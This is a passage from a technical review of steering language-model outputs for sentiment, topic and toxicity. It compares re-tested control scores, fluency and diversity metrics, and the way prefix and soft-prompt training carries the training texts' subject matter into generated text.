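With $V$ at 50,000 and $C$ at 100,000, the expected number of distinct words is about 43,200. A pool with 20,000 distinct words would score 0.20 on distinct-1 and 0.46 on the adjusted measure. Across ten dialogue systems, the adjusted score agreed better than distinct-1 with human diversity ratings, with rank correlations of 0.62 against 0.42 on one dataset and 0.65 against 0.62 on the other. It still fell with length on Twitter text, so the adjustment reduces the dependence on length but does not remove it.

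*Diverse, not Short* (2025) ranks each text only against others of the same length, using 800,000 stories as the reference. A developer comparing two prefixes can more easily generate the same number of texts at the same length from the same openings, which makes plain distinct-n a fair measure.

### Twelve systems under the same tests

Published control scores are hard to compare because each team picks its own openings, classifier and output length. Lorandi and Belz ran twelve systems under the same conditions. They searched a large archive of language-processing papers in September 2023 and found 110 that proposed a control method. Of these, 44 covered sentiment, topic or required keywords, and only ten came with usable code and trained models. Two of the ten used incompatible topics, so they tested the other eight alongside two much-cited older systems and two general-purpose models,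 Falcon 40B Instruct and LLaMa2 70B chat, which they steered with written prompts.

Each system continued four sets of openings: 35 short ones from an earlier control paper, the 5,000 neutral web openings from the DExperts work, 1,571 story openings and 625 captions. It generated one text for each combination of opening and requested value, and Lorandi and Belz repeated everything with three random seeds. They weighted each set by its size when averaging the results, so the web openings make up 69% of every overall score. They measured control by averaging the results of three classifiers, each built on a different model. They measured fluency with SLOR, averaged over two reference models, and diversity with distinct-n.

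The table gives the percentage of texts with the requested sentiment. For the two general-purpose models, it shows results from a plain instruction, because adding two worked examples to the prompt lowered both models' scores.

| System | How it steers | DistilBERT | T5 | DeBERTa | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | Prefix | 92.8 | 92.8 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| DisCup | Soft prompt trained with a discriminator | 92.9 | 92.5 | 89.1 | 91.5 |
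| GeDi | Decoding-time guidance | 95.0 | 97.6 | 81.0 | 91.2 |
| LLaMa2 70B chat | Written prompt | 90.6 | 92.3 | 89.3 | 90.7 |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | Written prompt | 79.8 | 79.7 | 79.9 | 79.8 |
| PPLM | Decoding-time guidance | 74.8 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 73.8 |
| BOLT | Decoding-time guidance | 65.0 | 62.6 | 63.2 | 63.6 |
| CAT-PAW | Decoding-time guidance | 61.2 | 60.8 | 61.2 | 61.1 |
| DExperts | Decoding-time guidance | 50.5 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 50.4 |

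The two systems with trained vectors, DisCup and Prior CTG, score highest in the re-test, although their lead over GeDi and LLaMa2 is too small to mean much. DisCup trains its soft prompt with a discriminator, and Prior CTG derives its prefixes from a compact space that it learns and then reshapes. No system in the re-test uses a plainly trained prefix or soft prompt, so these scores don't measure how well plain training works.

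GeDi's score depends heavily on the classifier. It gets 97.6% with T5, the best score in the table, but 81.0% with DeBERTa. When Lorandi and Belz tested the classifiers on restaurant and shop reviews from Yelp with known labels, T5 was right 95.2% of the time and DeBERTa 85.7%. DeBERTa's precision was 98% but its recall was only 73%, which probably means that it labelled about a quarter of the positive reviews negative.

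That bias would hurt GeDi's positive texts in particular. It also affects the ranking. Of the three classifiers, only DeBERTa, which comes from the team that built Prior CTG, ranks Prior CTG first. When Lorandi and Belz count a text as correct if at least two classifiers assign it the requested sentiment, GeDi leads with 97.4%, followed by DisCup with 92.9% and Prior CTG with 92.4%. The safest reading is that the three systems control sentiment about equally well.

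Topic control was harder. Prior CTG reached 84.3% and GeDi 84.0%, compared with 55.6% for LLaMa2 with a plain instruction and 25% for chance. PPLM reached 72.1%, but it has no sports, business or world-news topic, so its average presumably covers only science and technology, the easiest of the four topics for every system. DisCup controls only sentiment.

Lorandi and Belz gave every system the same openings but kept each team's own settings, which differ in ways that affect the scores. Prior CTG steers GPT-2 Medium, DisCup steers GPT-2 Large and GeDi steers GPT-2 XL. The maximum output length is 20 tokens for DisCup and DExperts, 50 for Prior CTG and 100 for GeDi and the general-purpose models. A longer text gives a system more room to express a sentiment, and length also changes perplexity and distinct-n.

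### Disagreement between the fluency scores

Lorandi and Belz measured fluency in sentiment control with both perplexity and SLOR, and the two scores ranked almost every system differently. Falcon with a plain instruction had a perplexity of 1,911, eleventh of thirteen entries, but came fifth on SLOR. Prior CTG was fifth on perplexity and eighth on SLOR. Low perplexity and high SLOR both indicate fluency, so the correlation between the scores would be close to −1 if they agreed. It was −0.07, but −0.98 without the two general-purpose models, so nearly all the disagreement comes from those two.

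Lorandi and Belz's explanation is that perplexity penalises good text with uncommon wording, and SLOR corrects for that. The averaging method may matter as much, because perplexity is an exponential and one very odd text can dominate the mean. If 99 texts have a perplexity of 30 and one has 100,000, the mean is about 1,030. Averaging the logarithms first, as SLOR in effect does, gives about 33. A few very short or broken outputs could therefore produce Falcon's figure. This is an inference from the formulas, and calculating the median perplexity would be an easy way to test it.

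A weakness of SLOR is that repetition raises it. In topic control, CTRL, a model trained from scratch to follow control codes, had the highest SLOR by some margin and by far the most repetitive output. Lorandi and Belz take this to mean that CTRL stays fluent despite its low diversity, but the score can't show whether a reader would agree.

### Re-tested against original scores

For six systems, Lorandi and Belz could compare their results with those in the original papers on the same set of openings, which gives eight pairs of scores.

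| System and attribute | Original score (%) | Re-tested score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG, sentiment | 99.7 | 91.6 |
| Prior CTG, topic | 97.8 | 89.7 |
| DisCup, sentiment | 94.3 | 92.2 |
| DExperts, sentiment | 95.4 | 50.5 |
| BOLT, sentiment | 80.1 | 64.9 |
| PPLM, sentiment | 78.8 | 82.2 |
| CAT-PAW, sentiment | 52.1 | 65.2 |
| CAT-PAW, topic | 49.1 | 76.5 |

Five scores fell and three rose. The correlation between the two columns is 0.31 and is not statistically significant, but DExperts has a large effect on that number. Without it, the correlation over the other seven pairs is about 0.74. Published scores roughly predicted the order of these systems under another team's tests, but were a poor guide to the exact percentages.

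DisCup's score barely changed, while Prior CTG's fell eight points on both attributes. *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques* (2024), which re-ran the automatic tests of several control methods, found that such reruns do not always match the original results and can expose reporting errors in them. The eight pairs of scores are not enough to tell whether Prior CTG's drop comes from such an error or from the new test conditions. The change of classifiers can't easily explain the whole drop, since the original DeBERTa classifier was one of the three and gave Prior CTG 92.3% across all the openings. Differences in generation settings could account for some of it.

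### Why DExperts scored at chance

DExperts is the one dramatic failure in the re-test. It steers a frozen model with two smaller models, one that its developers fine-tuned on positive texts and one on negative texts. At each step it adds the difference between their scores for each token to the frozen model's scores:

$$\tilde z = z+\alpha\,(z^{+}-z^{-}).$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. Liu, Sap and colleagues used 3.2 for positive text and −3.2 for negative text. At $\alpha=0$ the second term vanishes and only the frozen model remains.

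Lorandi and Belz list $\alpha$ as 0.0 for DExperts in their re-test settings, which would leave the model unsteered, and the results fit that value. Liu, Sap and colleagues chose the neutral openings so that plain GPT-2 Large would continue them with positive text about half the time (50.02%). An unsteered model would therefore match about half of the requests for positive text and half of those for negative text. DExperts scored 50.5% on these openings in the re-test, and its score over the four sets was between 50.3% and 50.5% with all three classifiers. In the original experiments, 94.5% of texts were positive under positive steering and 3.8% under negative steering, so on average 95.4% matched the requested sentiment, as published.

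A different mistake could produce the same score. According to its developers' instructions, *DExperts* needs a negative $\alpha$ for negative steering. If someone used +3.2 for both requests, nearly all texts would be positive and about half would again match the request. The listed value makes the first explanation more likely, but either way the run would not have tested the method.

The claim that steering was inactive is an inference. Lorandi and Belz do not discuss the setting, and they state that they used the original papers' values, so the 0.0 could be an error in the list. Re-running DExperts with $\alpha$ at 3.2 and −3.2 would settle the question. Until then, its 50% score is not evidence that decoding-time guidance is weaker than trained vectors. Multi CTG, another system in the re-test, also scored at chance when asked for two attributes at once, and its set-up is worth checking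 too.

### Limits of the re-test

Lorandi and Belz used only automatic scores, which they acknowledge may miss coherence or appropriateness. None of these scores measures whether a continuation fits its opening. Liu, Sap and colleagues had three raters compare each pair of continuations and choose the one that better matched the requested sentiment, the more fluent one and the one that followed more naturally from the opening. When the task was to turn positive openings negative, GeDi came close to DExperts on sentiment but did much worse on fluency and fit.

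The openings are also fairly easy, because the largest set is neutral by design and none of the sets deliberately opposes the requested sentiment. Scores can be much lower when openings do oppose it, as with the 36.4% that DExperts scored on negative openings.

Nearly all the specialised systems steer models from the GPT-2 period, and the two general-purpose models date from 2023. LLaMa2 came within two points of Prior CTG on sentiment with a plain one-sentence instruction. Current models follow instructions much better, so Lorandi and Belz's conclusion that specialised systems outperform general-purpose models applies to the models of 2023. They did not test whether a trained prefix still beats a written prompt on a 2026 model.

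### What to report

A developer who tests a cheerful prefix, or publishes one, should report:

- the number and source of the openings, and whether they are neutral or pull against the attribute;
- control effectiveness for the frozen model without the prefix, on the same openings;
- the score from each classifier separately, with the kind of text it learned from and its accuracy on a small hand-labelled sample of outputs;
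- the number of texts, their maximum length and the number of random seeds, with the spread between seeds;
- distinct-1, distinct-2 and distinct-3 for a fixed number of equally long continuations per opening, and whether the count pools different openings;
- the median perplexity and the SLOR, with the name of the reference model;
- every generation setting, including the strength of steering, and proof that changing the strength changes the score;
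- human ratings of at least a hundred or so texts for the attribute, fluency and fit with the opening.

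## Training on text that has the attribute: control gained and subject matter carried over

A developer who wants cheerful text can collect cheerful texts, train vectors on them in the ordinary way, and put those vectors in front of every prompt. This is the simplest procedure, and it needs neither a discriminator nor texts with the opposite attribute. On GPT-2 it gives control over sentiment and topic, although a typed instruction controls sentiment about as well. It also makes the output resemble the collected texts in unintended ways. If the cheerful texts are film reviews, the model tends to write about films.

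### Control from plain training alone

Qian and colleagues measured plain prefix-tuning on GPT-2 medium as a baseline for their method, which adds examples with the opposite attribute. They used 11,250 IMDb film reviews to train a ten-position prefix for each sentiment, then generated 45 continuations of up to 50 tokens for each of 15 very short openings. They scored the continuations with a classifier trained on Yelp reviews rather than film reviews, which makes shared errors less likely.

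They ran similar tests for toxicity and for topic, using four news topics from one dataset and 14 encyclopaedia topics from another. The table gives their results in percent. Higher is better in the first four rows, and lower is better in the last.

| Target | Frozen GPT-2 medium | Written prompt | Plain prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative sentiment | 43.8 | 71.6 | 65.1 |
| Positive sentiment | 56.2 | 74.4 | 75.5 |
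| Topic, 4 choices | 25.0 | 69.7 | 85.5 |
| Topic, 14 choices | 7.2 | 46.6 | 56.5 |
| Toxicity | 57.4 | 62.3 | 51.7 |

The prefixes added about 20 points of control for each sentiment. Perplexity rose only from 13.6 to about 14, so by that measure the text stayed about as fluent. But the written prompt, a single sentence such as "This is a negative review:", did better than the prefix on negative sentiment and about as well on positive, since a one-point gap could easily be chance with 675 texts per sentiment. Training on thousands of labelled reviews therefore gave no more control than one typed sentence, even with a model that follows instructions poorly.

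Plain training was worthwhile for topic control, where it beat the written prompt by about 16 points with four topics and 10 points with fourteen. A plausible reason is that thousands of examples show what belongs in a news category better than a label such as "world" does. With fourteen topics, the prefix still missed the intended topic almost half the time. Each prefix was trained only on text from its own topic, so nothing in training pushed it towards the features that separate similar topics, such as two kinds of place.

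### Why it fails on toxicity

For toxicity, Qian and colleagues trained on a public dataset of comments labelled for toxicity. They tested on 203 openings that are not very toxic themselves but tend to draw toxic continuations, and generated 20 continuations for each. The prefix lowered toxicity by less than six points and raised perplexity from 37 to 79. The written prompt, "This is a non-toxic comment:", made the output slightly more toxic.

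The result is weak because the vectors are trained only to raise the probability of tokens that occur in the collection. Tokens that never occur lose probability only because the total must stay at one. This is enough for positive sentiment, since cheerful reviews share a vocabulary, and as "warm" and "funny" become more likely, "dull" becomes less likely. Civil comments have no such vocabulary, because all they share is the absence of uncivil language.

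If the frozen model gives an insult a probability of 0.10 after a heated opening, lowering that probability improves hardly any term in the training sum, because civil comments seldom contain such openings. Although the vectors learn what to say, they don't learn what to avoid. Qian and colleagues similarly argue that detoxification requires the model to avoid certain words depending on the context, which plain prefix-tuning cannot teach.

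Zhang and Song got a similar result with a soft prompt for GPT-2 large. They trained it on about 1.4 million non-toxic comments, so a shortage of data can't explain the result. On 10,000 non-toxic openings, the average toxicity probability was 0.108, compared with 0.089 for a fully fine-tuned model and 0.086 for the decoding-time method DExperts. The soft prompt had the lowest perplexity of all the methods they tested, 27.4, so a developer who looked only at fluency would have picked it.

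### How the subject matter gets in

Carry-over means that features of the training texts other than the attribute appear in the output. It follows directly from the training formula, and a small calculation shows how strong the effect is.

Suppose a review begins "This film is warm and funny", and the vectors raise the probability of "film" after "This" from the frozen model's 0.001 to 0.03. The loss for that token falls by the natural logarithm of 30, about 3.4. Raising "funny" from 0.02 to 0.05 lowers the loss by only 0.9. The loss formula doesn't distinguish words that express sentiment from words that name the subject. In this example, learning the subject reduces the loss nearly four times as much as learning the sentiment, and the subject recurs in almost every review.

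Plain training maximises the probability of a collection of texts, which brings the model's output distribution as close as possible to the collection's. If the collection consists of positive film reviews, the ideal result is a model that writes positive film reviews. Successful training therefore carries over the subject matter as well as the sentiment, and better optimisation should make this carry-over worse.

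The formula also suggests that the simplest precaution is to choose training texts on varied subjects. Positive texts about clinics, football, software and cookery share their sentiment but not their subject, so storing any one subject in the vectors does little to reduce the training loss. The vectors would still pick up anything else the texts have in common. If every text is a customer review, for example, the model may tend to write reviews.

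### Film reviews in a story about Medicaid

Zhang and Song directly measured how much subject matter carried over from the training text. They trained two soft prompts of ten vectors each for GPT-2 large, one for positive text and one for negative, on SST-5, a set of film-review sentences graded for sentiment. A small recurrent network produced the vectors during training, much as Li and Liang's network does for prefixes. The model then continued 5,000 neutral, 2,500 negative and 2,500 positive openings from general web pages. Each continuation was up to 20 tokens long, with every token sampled from the ten most probable.

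They then counted how many outputs contained at least one of ten film words. The table compares the plain soft prompts with a fully fine-tuned model and DExperts. An opposing opening leans towards the other sentiment.

| Method and target | Control from neutral openings (%) | Control from opposing openings (%) | Outputs with a film word (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain soft prompt, positive | 78.1 | 40.9 | 69.6 |
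| Full fine-tuning, positive | 61.8 | 14.2 | 4.2 |
| DExperts, positive | 94.5 | 36.4 | 3.5 |
| Plain soft prompt, negative | 73.2 | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| Full fine-tuning, negative | 66.7 | 12.6 | 3.3 |
| DExperts, negative | 96.2 | 64.0 | 2.7 |

With the positive soft prompt in front of the doctors' sentence, GPT-2 large described the Medicaid patients as "a segment that's not well represented elsewhere in the film". The continuation is fluent, but it is neither positive nor about medicine. In another case, the model continued an opening about getting help with moving to something, apparently from a software help page, as a list entry for the comedies *Office Space* and *The Big Lebowski*.

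Some of the control in the table may come from the change of subject. The positive soft prompt produced positive continuations for 40.9% of negative openings, more than DExperts and nearly three times as many as full fine-tuning. A text can become positive by dropping an unhappy news story and praising a film instead. Measuring control separately for outputs with and without film words would show how much this matters, but Zhang and Song do not report that split.

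The classifier probably also inflates the soft prompts' score. It was trained on SST-2, a two-label version of the same collection of film-review sentences, so output about films resembles its training data. A human reader would therefore probably call the text positive less than 78.1% of the time.

For that reason, 78.1% is probably a generous estimate of how often a human reader would call the text positive.

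Five human raters also scored 80 texts, 20 from each of four systems, from 0 to 10. The plain soft prompts got 6.3 for fit with the opening, the lowest of the four, against 6.9 for DExperts. Their fluency score of 6.4 was level with the older system CTRL and just behind DExperts. The sample is too small for the gap in fit to be strong evidence, but its direction agrees with the film-word count. Zhang and Song attribute the low fit score to the raters' feeling that the text kept digressing.

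### What a list of ten words can detect

Zhang and Song picked ten film-related words from the most frequent words in SST-5: "movie", "movies", "film", "films", "story", "director", "directors", "comedy", "audience" and "drama". Such a list works well for detecting a large drift towards a known subject. Some hits will be false, because words such as "story" and "director" are also common in other contexts. Most of the other steering methods scored between 1% and 5% on the same kind of openings, which gives a rough idea of the false-hit rate, so false hits can account for only a few points of the soft prompts' 69.6%.

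The ten-word list also misses film titles and words such as "actor", "plot", "scene" and "characters", so the count is closer to a minimum for film content. It doesn't measure tone, sentence length or the habit of passing verdicts. For example, one plain output in Zhang and Song's samples continues a sentence about a man accused of "doctrinal sins" and then starts a new one with "The result is the", a stock phrase of reviewers, but contains none of the ten words.

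The measure's rates for 20-token and 100-token texts aren't comparable, because a longer output has more chances to include a listed word. The list is also specific to its corpus, so vectors trained on restaurant reviews would need a new one. A more general check is to generate text from the same openings with and without the vectors, then rank words by how much more often they appear with the vectors. For a cheerful prefix, "wonderful" should rank near the top. If "film" does too, the vectors have also carried over subject matter from the training text.

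The comparison with full fine-tuning is weaker than the table suggests. Zhang and Song generated the soft prompts' outputs themselves, but for the fine-tuned model and DExperts they reused texts that Liu, Sap and colleagues had published, with those researchers' sampling settings. They describe the fine-tuned model's training text only as a sentiment corpus. Sampling from only the ten most likely tokens also favours whatever the vectors have made most probable, which here includes film words. The figures show that plain soft prompts carried over a great deal of subject matter, but not that full fine-tuning on the same reviews, with the same sampling, would have carried over less.

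### Better results on unfamiliar subjects

Other experiments seem to show the opposite. In them, a frozen model with trained vectors handled unfamiliar subject matter better than a fully fine-tuned model did.

Li and Liang used WebNLG, a dataset of 22,000 examples in which the model turns a few facts into a sentence or two. The facts are grouped into categories by subject, such as monuments. Half of the test set comes from the nine categories in the training data, and the other half from five categories that are not. The table shows BLEU scores.

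| Model and method | Seen categories | Unseen categories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium, full fine-tuning | 64.2 | 27.7 |
| GPT-2 medium, adapter (3% of weights) | 60.4 | 48.3 |
| GPT-2 medium, prefix (0.1%) | 62.9 | 45.6 |
| GPT-2 large, full fine-tuning | 65.3 | 43.1 |
| GPT-2 large, prefix | 63.4 | 47.7 |

Full fine-tuning was slightly better than prefix-tuning on familiar categories and much worse on new ones. The adapter did at least as well as the prefix on new categories, so the advantage there seems to come from leaving the original weights alone, not from prefixes themselves. That advantage shrinks quickly with model size, from 18 points on GPT-2 medium to under 5 on GPT-2 large. Li and Liang quote a still better result for unseen categories, 52.8, from a fully fine-tuned T5-large, which had different pretraining. A fully fine-tuned model can therefore still generalise if it is good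 enough to start with.

Li and Liang found a smaller effect in summarisation. After training on news articles and testing on sports articles, the prefix scored 31.5 and full fine-tuning 30.3 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary. When the training and test articles came from different sections of the news, the scores were 31.5 and 31.2. On the ordinary test set, where the subjects matched, full fine-tuning scored higher, at 37.3 to the prefix's 36.1. They suggest that preserving the pretrained weights may help with new domains, but they call the reason for the gain an open question.

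Lester and colleagues ran the corresponding test for soft prompts in T5. They trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested without further training on six other question-answering sets. On SQuAD itself the two methods tied, at 94.8 for the soft prompt and 94.9 for full fine-tuning. On the new sets the soft prompt won four times and lost twice:

| Test set | Source of the passages | Full fine-tuning (F1) | Soft prompt (F1) |
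|---|---|---|---|
| TextbookQA | Textbooks | 54.3 | 66.8 |
| BioASQ | Biomedicine | 77.9 | 79.1 |
| RACE | Exams | 59.8 | 60.7 |
| RE | Wikipedia | 88.4 | 88.8 |
| DuoRC | Films | 68.9 | 67.7 |
| DROP | Wikipedia | 68.9 | 67.1 |

F1 here measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. Across all six datasets, the soft prompt scores two points higher on average, but that lead comes entirely from TextbookQA. Without it, the average difference is −0.1. Lester and colleagues observe that the gains are larger where the domain shift is larger, which fits TextbookQA and, to a lesser extent, BioASQ. DuoRC fits less well, since film plots differ quite a bit from SQuAD's passages and the soft prompt did worse there.

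They also tested whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing. A soft prompt trained on pairs of questions from the website Quora judged pairs of news sentences with 76.3% accuracy, against 73.1% for full fine-tuning. When the models were trained on the news pairs and tested on the Quora pairs, accuracy was almost level, at 75.4% against 74.9%, and full fine-tuning had the better F1. Overall, trained vectors coped with new subjects in these tests at least as well as full fine-tuning, and sometimes far better.

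### Why both findings can hold

Freezing a model's weights helps prevent it from learning the quirks of individual training examples, but does little to prevent it from learning what they all have in common. Lester and colleagues explain their results by saying that a frozen model is less able to memorise word-level cues and accidental correlations in the training data, yet the film words in Zhang and Song's outputs look like such a correlation. Ten vectors for GPT-2 large hold 12,800 numbers, which is too few to memorise thousands of reviews one by one. Encoding a subject that all the reviews share takes far less capacity, since the single word "film" would convey most of it.

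A more important difference between the tasks is whether the input supplies the subject. In WebNLG the model receives the facts before it writes, and the training loss counts only the tokens of the description. If the facts mention a monument, the word "monument" is already likely, so storing the subject in the vectors barely reduces the loss. The same is true of question answering, where the passage supplies the subject. Attribute control has no separate input, and the loss counts every token of the review from the first one. The vectors must make the review likely without any other context, so storing the subject reduces the loss substantially.

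The opening is also short when the developer uses the vectors, which probably makes the carry-over worse. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* argues that a prefix can dominate a short input because the prefix and the text compete for a fixed total of attention. If the prefix has a total weight of 1 and each token of text a weight of 0.25, the prefix takes 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40%, of the attention with a six-token opening, but only about 1% with a 400-token article. The actual shares vary by layer and head, but this pattern would help explain why a few words about Medicaid do little to counter vectors that favour film reviews. The paper applies the argument to accuracy on classification and reasoning tasks, so it is not a tested account of carry-over.

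The measures also differ, since BLEU and F1 reward correct answers on unfamiliar inputs while the film-word count penalises bringing in an unrelated subject. A prefix could therefore do well on one and badly on the other. The film-word count is the more relevant evidence for writing cheerful continuations, because it was measured on the same kind of task. The results on unseen categories are more relevant to rewriting a given text in a cheerful tone, because there the input fixes the subject.

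This comparison suggests training the vectors on continuations only, by feeding the first sentence of each review to the model but leaving it out of the training loss. That sentence would then supply much of the subject, so the vectors would probably store less of it. Longer openings should also reduce carry-over, for the same reason. Zhang and Song's experiment did not test either prediction.

### Subtracting what the whole dataset shares

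*Focused Prefix Tuning for Controllable Text Generation* trains a second prefix to capture carry-over. The paper defines an implicit attribute as an unlabelled property that most of a dataset shares. A topic classifier assigned up to 98% of IMDb reviews to science and technology. The classifier's topics come from news and don't include cinema, so "science and technology" is best understood as its label for film reviews.

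The paper also proposes that carry-over could damage control itself. In this account, vectors trained on IMDb first draw the text towards the implicit attribute, and text of that kind then brings in other properties, including the wrong sentiment. As evidence, the paper reports that plain prefix-tuning matched the requested sentiment 71.9% of the time and the implicit topic 90.6% of the time, while DExperts matched them 82.0% and 76.5% of the time. The idea is reasonable, but the two methods differ in too many respects for this comparison to establish a cause.

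The method, focused prefix tuning, trains a specific prefix on the texts with the wanted attribute, for example the positive reviews, and a general prefix on the whole dataset, positive and negative together. Both use plain training. During generation the frozen model runs once with each prefix, and the program combines the two sets of token scores:

$$\tilde z=\alpha\,z^{\text{specific}}-(\alpha-1)\,z^{\text{general}}.$$

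The strength $\alpha$ is greater than 1. Before combining the scores, the program also discards tokens that are very unlikely under the specific prefix, to keep the text fluent. A small rearrangement makes the effect clearer:

$$\tilde z=z^{\text{specific}}+(\alpha-1)\,(z^{\text{specific}}-z^{\text{general}}).$$

Suppose $\alpha=2$ and "wonderful" has a score of 4 with the specific prefix and 3 with the general one. The formula raises its score to 5. "Terrible", with scores of 2 and 3, falls to 1. "Film" scores 5 with both prefixes, because every review is about a film, and it stays at 5. The formula amplifies what distinguishes the positive reviews from the rest and leaves the specific prefix's scores for the shared subject unchanged. Film words fall only relative to the positive words, whose scores have risen.

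The sentiment results on GPT-2 medium look as this arithmetic would predict. The last column shows bias, the paper's term for how far the share of outputs in the implicit topic is from 50%.

| Method | Requested sentiment (%) | Perplexity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen GPT-2 medium | 52.9 | 68.5 | 27.5 |
| Plain prefix | 71.9 | 21.8 | 40.6 |
| Focused prefix tuning | 80.3 | 20.5 | 34.8 |
| The same, with the frozen model in place of the general prefix | 67.9 | 22.4 | 40.0 |
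| DExperts | 82.0 | 41.6 | 26.5 |

Focused prefix tuning scored eight points higher on control than the plain prefix and about six points lower on bias. But the plain prefix had raised bias by 13 points over the frozen model, so more than half of the carry-over remained. In one sample that shows this carry-over, the model was given the opening "The last time" and asked for positive text, and it wrote about seeing a film that became a turning point in the writer's career.

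DExperts has almost the same bias as the frozen model, and its formula suggests why. The score for "film" cancels in the difference between its positive and negative models, so the word stays where the frozen model put it. The two prefixes could do the same:

$$\tilde z=z^{\text{frozen}}+\alpha\,(z^{\text{specific}}-z^{\text{general}}).$$

This should remove more of the subject matter than the published formula does, but it requires running the model a third time for every token. None of the variants in the paper combines the scores this way.

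For topic control, focused prefix tuning had little carry-over to remove. The implicit attribute was negative sentiment, which the paper found in most news texts, but the plain prefix's bias was 13.9, slightly below the frozen model's 14.5. Focused prefix tuning raised control from 84.8% to 86.5%. Carry-over affects only some training collections, and a developer can check for it before applying a remedy.

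Running the model with two prefixes took 2.5 seconds per sample, compared with 1.3 seconds for a plain prefix, so the developer gives up speed, one of the main advantages of trained vectors over decoding-time guidance.

### Tests on newer models

Recent work has tested trained vectors outside their training domain on much stronger models, though mostly for skills and not for attributes such as sentiment. The most thorough study is *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026). They took a frozen model with about four billion weights and four copies of it that reinforcement learning had specialised in mathematics, code, science and following instructions. For each specialist, they collected answers that passed an automatic check and trained a soft prompt of 256 vectors to make those answers more probable given the question.

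The soft prompt for following instructions also helped with programming, which it had not seen in training. It raised the frozen model's score on a coding benchmark from 58.6% to 62.6%. The specialist model whose answers it had learned from had dropped to 52.7%, because reinforcement learning on one skill had damaged another. Li and Liang found the same pattern in 2021, but it is stronger here because the specialist model itself was damaged.

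Zhang and colleagues also placed all four soft prompts together in front of the input and tested them on six benchmarks outside the four domains, from closed-book trivia to financial reasoning. The average score was 56.6%, compared with 50.3% for the frozen model alone, 53.8% for adapters trained on the same answers and 53.5% for a single model retrained to imitate all four specialists. The soft prompts improved on the frozen model in five of the six benchmarks and scored 0.4 points lower on the sixth, which tests truthfulness. These results come from one model and one set of domains. The benchmarks measure refusals, truthfulness, tool calls, knowledge and reasoning, so they would not show whether the answers also picked up an unwanted subject or manner.

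The manner of the training text does seem to carry over. In a separate analysis of a soft prompt for mathematics, Zhang and colleagues found that it mostly made the model stop and check its intermediate results, as the specialist model did. The soft prompt raised the probability of tokens such as "But" and "Check" and lowered that of "So" and "Thus". It closed 86.8% of the gap between the two models' next-token predictions, while written instructions to check the work closed at most 2.1%. The researchers wanted the manner that the training answers shared, and plain training picked it up by the same process that put films into a story about Medicaid.

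The words nearest to each soft-prompt vector, where Lester and colleagues looked for traces of a subject, reveal little about what the prompt has learned. In the analysis above, between 84% and 100% of the vectors in six newer models still had their starting word as the nearest neighbour after training, even though in five of the models the vectors had moved far from it. A developer therefore has to examine the output to look for carry-over.

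Results for prefixes on newer models are less encouraging. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* reports that, across six tests with few training examples, its redesigned method beat LoRA by an average of 8.1 points and ordinary prefix-tuning by 29.4, which puts ordinary prefix-tuning about 21 points behind LoRA. The paper attributes this weakness to competition for attention between prefix and text. Its tests cover classification, preference alignment and mathematics, so they don't show how well a prefix would steer sentiment, but they weaken the assumption that results from GPT-2 hold for newer, larger models.

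*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) trained a still smaller vector, the embedding of one invented word, and put that word in requests such as "Give me a ... answer". It steered behaviour better than a LoRA adapter trained on the same data with the same settings, though the comparison may be unfair because an adapter and a single embedding may need different learning rates. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) used the same idea on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small instruction-following model from Google, and contrasted the wanted answers with the model's default ones during training. The contrast identifies which difference the word should capture, which training on the wanted answers alone does not do. For an invented word that stood for short answers, the training texts averaged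 90 words and the model's default answers averaged 787.

Full-scale training of a chat model can pick up incidental features of the training text, just as plain training of ten vectors can. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) studied Tülu 3, an openly documented chat model, and traced unwanted behaviours back to incidental patterns in its training examples. Many of these accidental links survived the later reinforcement learning. The paper's method starts from a bad response, retrieves the 1,000 training examples with the most similar responses, and counts which features their questions share. The most frequent feature that also appears in the question behind the bad response is the likely trigger. A developer whose prefix unexpectedly steers text towards films could search the training texts in the same way, at far smaller scale.

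*Output Composability of QLoRA PEFT Modules for Plug-and-Play Attribute-Controlled Text Generation* (2026) is the closest recent counterpart to Zhang and Song's experiment for sentiment and topic. It trains adapters on film and business reviews to control both attributes in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and tests them on openings from other sources, including image captions. Because it doesn't train soft prompts, it is still unknown how strongly a soft prompt would push these models towards writing about films. Training ten soft-prompt vectors on the same reviews, continuing the same captions and counting the same ten words would measure this with little compute.

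## How much variety the output loses

Fifty cheerful continuations of the same prompt may read much alike for three reasons. The trained vectors may reproduce the style of a narrow set of training texts. The sampler may be set to choose from only a few tokens at each step. Or the similarity may come from the attribute itself, since cheerful texts share more words than texts in general do. If the sampling settings are the cause, retraining the vectors won't help.

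Zhang and Song give the most complete set of scores for trained vectors. They pooled the outputs for each task and computed distinct-1, distinct-2 and distinct-3, which the table lists in that order. DisCup is their soft prompt trained with a discriminator. The third row shows a related method that uses a discriminator to re-rank the unprompted frozen model's 70 most likely tokens during generation.

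| Method | Tokens it samples from | Positive | Negative | Non-toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain soft prompt | 10 likeliest | 0.14 / 0.48 / 0.73 | 0.14 / 0.49 / 0.72 | 0.12 / 0.47 / 0.74 |
| DisCup | 10 likeliest | 0.14 / 0.50 / 0.76 | 0.12 / 0.48 / 0.77 | 0.17 / 0.62 / 0.84 |
| Discriminator during generation | 70 likeliest | 0.16 / 0.52 / 0.76 | 0.23 / 0.68 / 0.83 | 0.20 / 0.67 / 0.83 |
| DExperts | top 90% of probability | 0.18 / 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.20 / 0.64 / 0.83 | 0.18 / 0.64 / 0.86 |
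| GeDi | top 90% of probability | 0.20 / 0.66 / 0.85 | 0.19 / 0.66 / 0.86 | 0.18 / 0.66 / 0.87 |
| Full fine-tuning | top 90% of probability | 0.20 / 0.64 / 0.84 | 0.19 / 0.63 / 0.83 | 0.17 / 0.62 / 0.85 |

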